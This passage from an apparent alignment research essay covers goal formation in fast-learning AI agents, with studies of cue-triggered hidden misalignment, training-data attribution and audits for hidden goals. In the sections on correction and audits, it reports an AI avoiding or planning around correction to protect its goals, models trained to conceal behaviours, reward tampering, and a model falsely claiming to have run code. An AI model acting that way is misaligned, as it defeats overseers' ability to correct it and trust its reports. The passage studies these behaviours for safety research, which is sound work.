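A developer who tested this model every few hundred updates wouldn't see the change happen but would see the result at the next test, because the bad answers were common. So a goal that forms between tests is a problem mainly if the agent can do serious harm before the next test, or if the tests don't reveal the goal. More frequent tests would help with the first problem.

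Learning after release is harder to deal with. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning throughout its life, which would make the real world a training environment that its programmers can't design. Its goals might change without any reward. In one of Byrnes's hypothetical cases, an AI has been scrupulously helpful for seven years when it reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above rocks. No test before release could have caught that change. A slow learner's goals could also drift after release, but occasional checks would be more likely to catch the drift while it was small.

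### Desires that have not shown yet

Byrnes wants to visit Paris but never has. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that this desire may one day affect what Byrnes does, but has had little or no effect so far. Someone who studied only Byrnes's past behaviour would have missed it, just as someone who watched well-fed rats avoid the salt lever could not have known that they would later chew it.

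Tests can miss bad behaviour in language models in a similar way. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied remedies for emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained poison. All the poisoned recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, such as one from a user who is bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rates for two other questions with a marine theme were 4.3% and 1.4%.

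They found the same pattern with insecure code. The cue here was an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a piece of Python text, and the rates are averages over eight questions:

| Model and training | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
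| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Asking more standard questions would hardly have helped, because almost none of them were distinguishing cases. The last row is more encouraging, because later training on good examples removed most of the misalignment even when the cue was present. But a tester who knew the cue would still need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. So the 120 good examples that seemed to reverse emergent misalignment in an OpenAI model may not have removed all of it.

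Another remedy is to add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. But the instruction can become a cue for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained new models on the personal details that had led an earlier model to take on a Hitler persona, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never identified as Hitler without an instruction. With the training instruction they did so nearly every time, and some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

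In a separate experiment with false answers to trivia questions, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers led to less misalignment than training it on another model's. When the training instruction was repeated, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's answers.

This behaviour was hidden because the training data showed the models when to behave badly as well as how, not because they learned it quickly. An agent that learns from one event could also have hidden behaviour, since that event happens in only one setting. This is more likely if shard theory is right that rewards create drives that are active only in particular settings.

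### When correction stops

A learner driven by prediction errors stops changing once its predictions are accurate, which is why Kamin's rats learned so little about the light. If "mugs in the kitchen" predicts every reward the robot gets, no error pushes its values towards the intended goal. The same is true of a slow learner, but a fast one reaches this point sooner, after a narrower range of experience. With a trapped prior, the correction may never come, because the expectation helps produce the feeling it predicts.

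An agent might also avoid anything that would correct it. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted, and calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". A designer would want an agent to do this only if the goal it is protecting is a good one.

An agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to behave this way. Byrnes imagines a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He refuses, because the project would fail if he stopped caring about it. Byrnes treats this as a strong tendency with exceptions, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they age. A commenter on *Perils* replies that the exception may not apply to a far more intelligent AI, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

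This argument applies only to an agent that understands itself and can foresee how an experience would change it. None of the game-playing agents showed any sign of these abilities. Byrnes also notes that an AI early in training would be too incompetent to protect its first, more or less random goals. So the risk is greatest for an agent that already knows a lot about the world when it forms its first strong desire. Dreamer 4 learned in roughly that order, from video first and from rewards later, though it could not protect its goals. A capable agent might also plan around its developers' attempts to correct it, which would weaken any check that relies on its behaviour.

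### One distinguishing case in a hundred

A small probability model helps to separate the effect of speed from everything else. Suppose that distinguishing cases turn up at random in 1% of episodes, that the learner starts with a wrong goal, and that one distinguishing case is enough to correct it. The chance of meeting at least one in n episodes is:

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Episodes | Chance of at least one distinguishing case |
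|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 299 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

A learner keeps the wrong goal more than 90% of the time if its desires stop updating after 10 episodes, but almost never if they stop after 1,000.

If the learner keeps learning, speed is an advantage. A fast learner meets its first case that distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one after 100 episodes on average, and corrects itself then. A slow learner that needs 20 such cases would take 2,000 episodes on average, and could be pursuing the wrong goal for much of that time.

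The same table applies to a tester who watches randomly chosen episodes. The tester needs 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a case where the wrong goal shows. A frozen agent needs this testing only once, but if the goal changes, the tester has to start again because the earlier episodes aren't evidence about the new goal. If the goal changes every 100 episodes, the tester has only a 63% chance of catching each goal before the next one replaces it. If it changes every 10 episodes, the chance is less than 10%.

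A fast learner could keep switching goals because misleading events affect it as strongly as informative ones. Suppose one episode in 400 contains a fluke, such as a faulty reward, that switches the learner back to the wrong goal. On average, it would have the right goal for 400 episodes, then the wrong one for 100 until an informative event corrected it, so it would be wrong a fifth of the time. A slow learner that followed the majority of these events would settle on the right goal, because informative events outnumber flukes four to one.

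In this model, the danger comes from freezing a goal or changing it repeatedly, not from learning it quickly. A robot that forms a goal on its first morning and keeps learning is safer than one that takes a month to form the same goal and then stops learning.

However, a learner can acquire a desire quickly and lose it slowly, so it is optimistic to assume that one case is enough to correct a wrong goal. In the cake example, the café gained its unearned value from one slice and lost it only over many visits. Rats that acquired an aversion from one illness needed several harmless tastes to get over it. To correct a wrong goal from one case, the learner has to work out which feature was wrong, as a reasoner with a short list of possible goals would.

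Distinguishing cases also don't arrive at random. A robot whose goal is to have mugs in the kitchen spends its time there. If that makes it miss nine out of ten distinguishing cases, the average wait for one grows from 100 episodes to 1,000. A tester can build such cases on purpose. If a fifth of the tests distinguish the goals, 14 tests are enough for the same 95% chance of including at least one that does. Minimax regret training is meant to find these cases automatically, but without it, somebody has to have thought of the kitchen as a possible goal.

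### Stopping or continuing

Freezing an agent's desires risks goal misgeneralization, but Byrnes argued in 2025 that letting them keep updating risks specification gaming. The longer the updates go on, the better the agent's desires match its reward function, including the parts its designer got wrong. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval might discover that it can get more approval by kidnapping people's families. The probability model leaves out the risk of specification gaming because it assumes that the rewards in distinguishing cases are correct.

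*The technical alignment problem* describes a sharper version of the dilemma. If a value function predicted reward perfectly, it would give a very high value to a plan to break into the reward system and set the reward to its maximum. If it doesn't predict reward perfectly, the agent's values by definition don't match the reward function. Byrnes proposes judging each update by whether it brings the agent closer to what the designer intended, even if it makes the agent's predictions of reward worse.

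Early stopping is a standard way to keep a learner from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers halt training when the learner has picked up the simple pattern in the data but not yet the noise. Byrnes doubts that this would work for goals, because the intended goal may not be the simpler one. "Don't mislead people" and "don't let people notice that they have been misled" both require a model of what other people believe. The second is more directly connected to people's annoyance, which the learner can see, so Byrnes expects the learner to pick it up first. In that case the agent has the wrong goal from the first update, and there is no good time to stop training.

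Byrnes considers more selective remedies. A designer could find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AI's world model, make it strongly desirable by hand, and let other desires keep changing as long as none grows strong enough to compete. An AI that already had good goals could protect them by avoiding experiences that would corrupt them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. Or the reward could depend on what the agent is thinking, and some updates could happen only in suitable conditions, as in Byrnes's account of compassion. Byrnes doesn't present any of these as a solution, and has become more pessimistic since 2023 about inserting a desire by hand.

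An inserted desire can go wrong because concepts change as the learner finds out more. Some situations fit one part of a concept and clash with another. For example, a person who isn't sure whether persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith counts as helping can think it over and see how they feel about it. Byrnes argues that an AI without human social instincts would have nothing comparable to consult, and could extend the concept in ways that people would find blatantly wrong.

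This limits how much better concepts can help a fast learner. A well-informed learner is more likely to have the right concept when its first reward arrives, but it may still attribute the reward to a different one, and the right concept's meaning may change over years of further learning.

The commenter who argued that culture is a source of values thinks Byrnes underestimates what reasoning can do here. Claude models already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from their training. People also reason from their instincts to new conclusions, and come to feel that those conclusions are right. The commenter points out that for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even those who saw it every day, and that this changed largely through ideas. If an AI can also extend its values by reasoning, they could keep developing sensibly after its rewards stop.

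Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. Moral movements also draw on feelings people already have, which is why none is devoted to whether trees have an even number of leaves. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine, but thinks this is because they imitate human writing, and expects future AI not to rely on such imitation. The two agree that reasoning can extend a value, but disagree about whether it can do so reliably without an innate sense of good and bad to check the result against.

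In the same discussion, Byrnes argues that animals rarely get stuck with what they first learned. A mouse that has learned to expect cheese from a smell will unlearn it fairly quickly if the cheese stops coming, so its behaviour depends mostly on its reward function and its current environment. Phobias and other fears that resist unlearning are exceptions. If brain-like AI turns out to be similar, it would unlearn many of its early mistakes, and specification gaming would be the greater worry in the long run.

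### Tracing a desire to the event that caused it

A wrong goal learned from a single event should be easy to trace. If the robot begins hoarding mugs one afternoon, its developer can look up what it was rewarded for that morning, delete the event from its stored experience, retrain it and see whether the hoarding stops. No developer could check ten thousand rewards this way. The evidence on how well tracing works is mixed, and it comes from language models, which learn from many examples at once.

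Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause. A small model got a bonus for including the nonsense word "QZXBT" in some of its answers during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. Standard tracing methods picked out the responsible answers four to five times as often as chance, but so did ranking the steps by how much they changed the network, without looking for any particular behaviour. Within the steps that had changed the network, no method did noticeably better than chance. The cause was real, because in an earlier, similar experiment, retraining without the responsible answers cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

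The methods could find the steps that mattered but not the particular answers within them. This limitation would matter less for an agent that learns from one event at a time, because each step contains only one event and finding the step would identify it.

Tracing has also worked on a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined the model OLMo 2 7B. After a late stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model often complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between refusing and complying, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference. Removing the 30,000 closest matches out of 378,000 cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected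 answers in those pairs cut it by 78%. The answers had been written by 20 other AI models, and leaving out the data from the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had less success removing ordinary behaviours by filtering training data. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. An AI judge found 97.3% of the risky examples, and removing the examples it flagged reduced misaligned answers from 18.72% to zero. They then tried to remove seven habits that another OLMo model appeared to pick up in training, including telling users that their feelings are valid. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible worked about as well as removing 10% at random. Training only on coding problems brought out most of the same habits.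 Their best explanation is that the model already had these habits as part of a general idea of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any training as an assistant activates that idea.

In such a case, a developer can use a log to identify the event that set off a behaviour, but not where the behaviour came from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the internal features that drive emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a developer who has found the decisive event may still need to know what the agent had learned before it.

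A designer could also build some of this record into the value function by keeping separate weights for each source of reward. Suppose the robot is rewarded once for delivering a mug in the kitchen and then once for charging its battery there. With a learning rate of 0.5, the linear rule leaves the kitchen with a value of 0.75. If the robot learns from each source separately, the kitchen ends up with 0.25 from deliveries and 0.50 from charging. The separate values add up to the same total, so the robot behaves as before, but its designer can see why it values the kitchen. Byrnes has floated the similar idea of recording a link from each new desire back to the drive behind it. The record would make an odd entry easier to spot, but it would not show whether the kitchen deserved any credit.

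### Auditing a model for hidden goals

When nobody knows which event to look for, developers have to examine the finished model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits when the investigator could only chat. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

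The audits' success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. For models trained on documents that described it, the best tool worked in more than 80% of audits. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Acquiring a desire from a reward seems closer to learning from demonstrations, because the learner gets no description of what it has come to want.

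Inspecting a model's internal activity can work well for detecting wrong goals under favourable conditions. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of two models with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. The auditors compared the models' internal activity with that of other models and found features linked to each objective. Suppressing those features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero.

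Another method looks at how easily a model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model with a hidden behaviour should need only a small push to show it openly. They fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a behaviour but let only a small, random fraction p of the adjustable numbers change. They then compared the result with unrestricted fine-tuning:

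R = (score when a fraction p can change) / (score when all can change)

A value near 1 means the small push was enough. The fraction has to be large enough for some model to learn something, but not so large that every model learns easily.

In the first experiment, five models ignored dangers, flattered users or behaved badly in some other way only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of trick prompt did not distinguish these models from harmless ones, but fine-tuning 5% of the numbers separated all five pairs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original they were built on, although the researchers had chosen ones that showed their behaviour fairly clearly. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't, but only in response to unusual prompts. With 5% of the numbers free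 to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs.

This comes close to a test for a desire that hasn't yet affected behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know what situation brings the behaviour out, but does need to suspect the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. For an agent that learns from single events, a log of recent rewards could suggest which behaviours to test for. After the robot's first morning, its developer could copy it several times and measure how quickly each copy learns to seek out mugs, blue things or the kitchen. Nobody has tried this on an agent that learned its goal from one reward.
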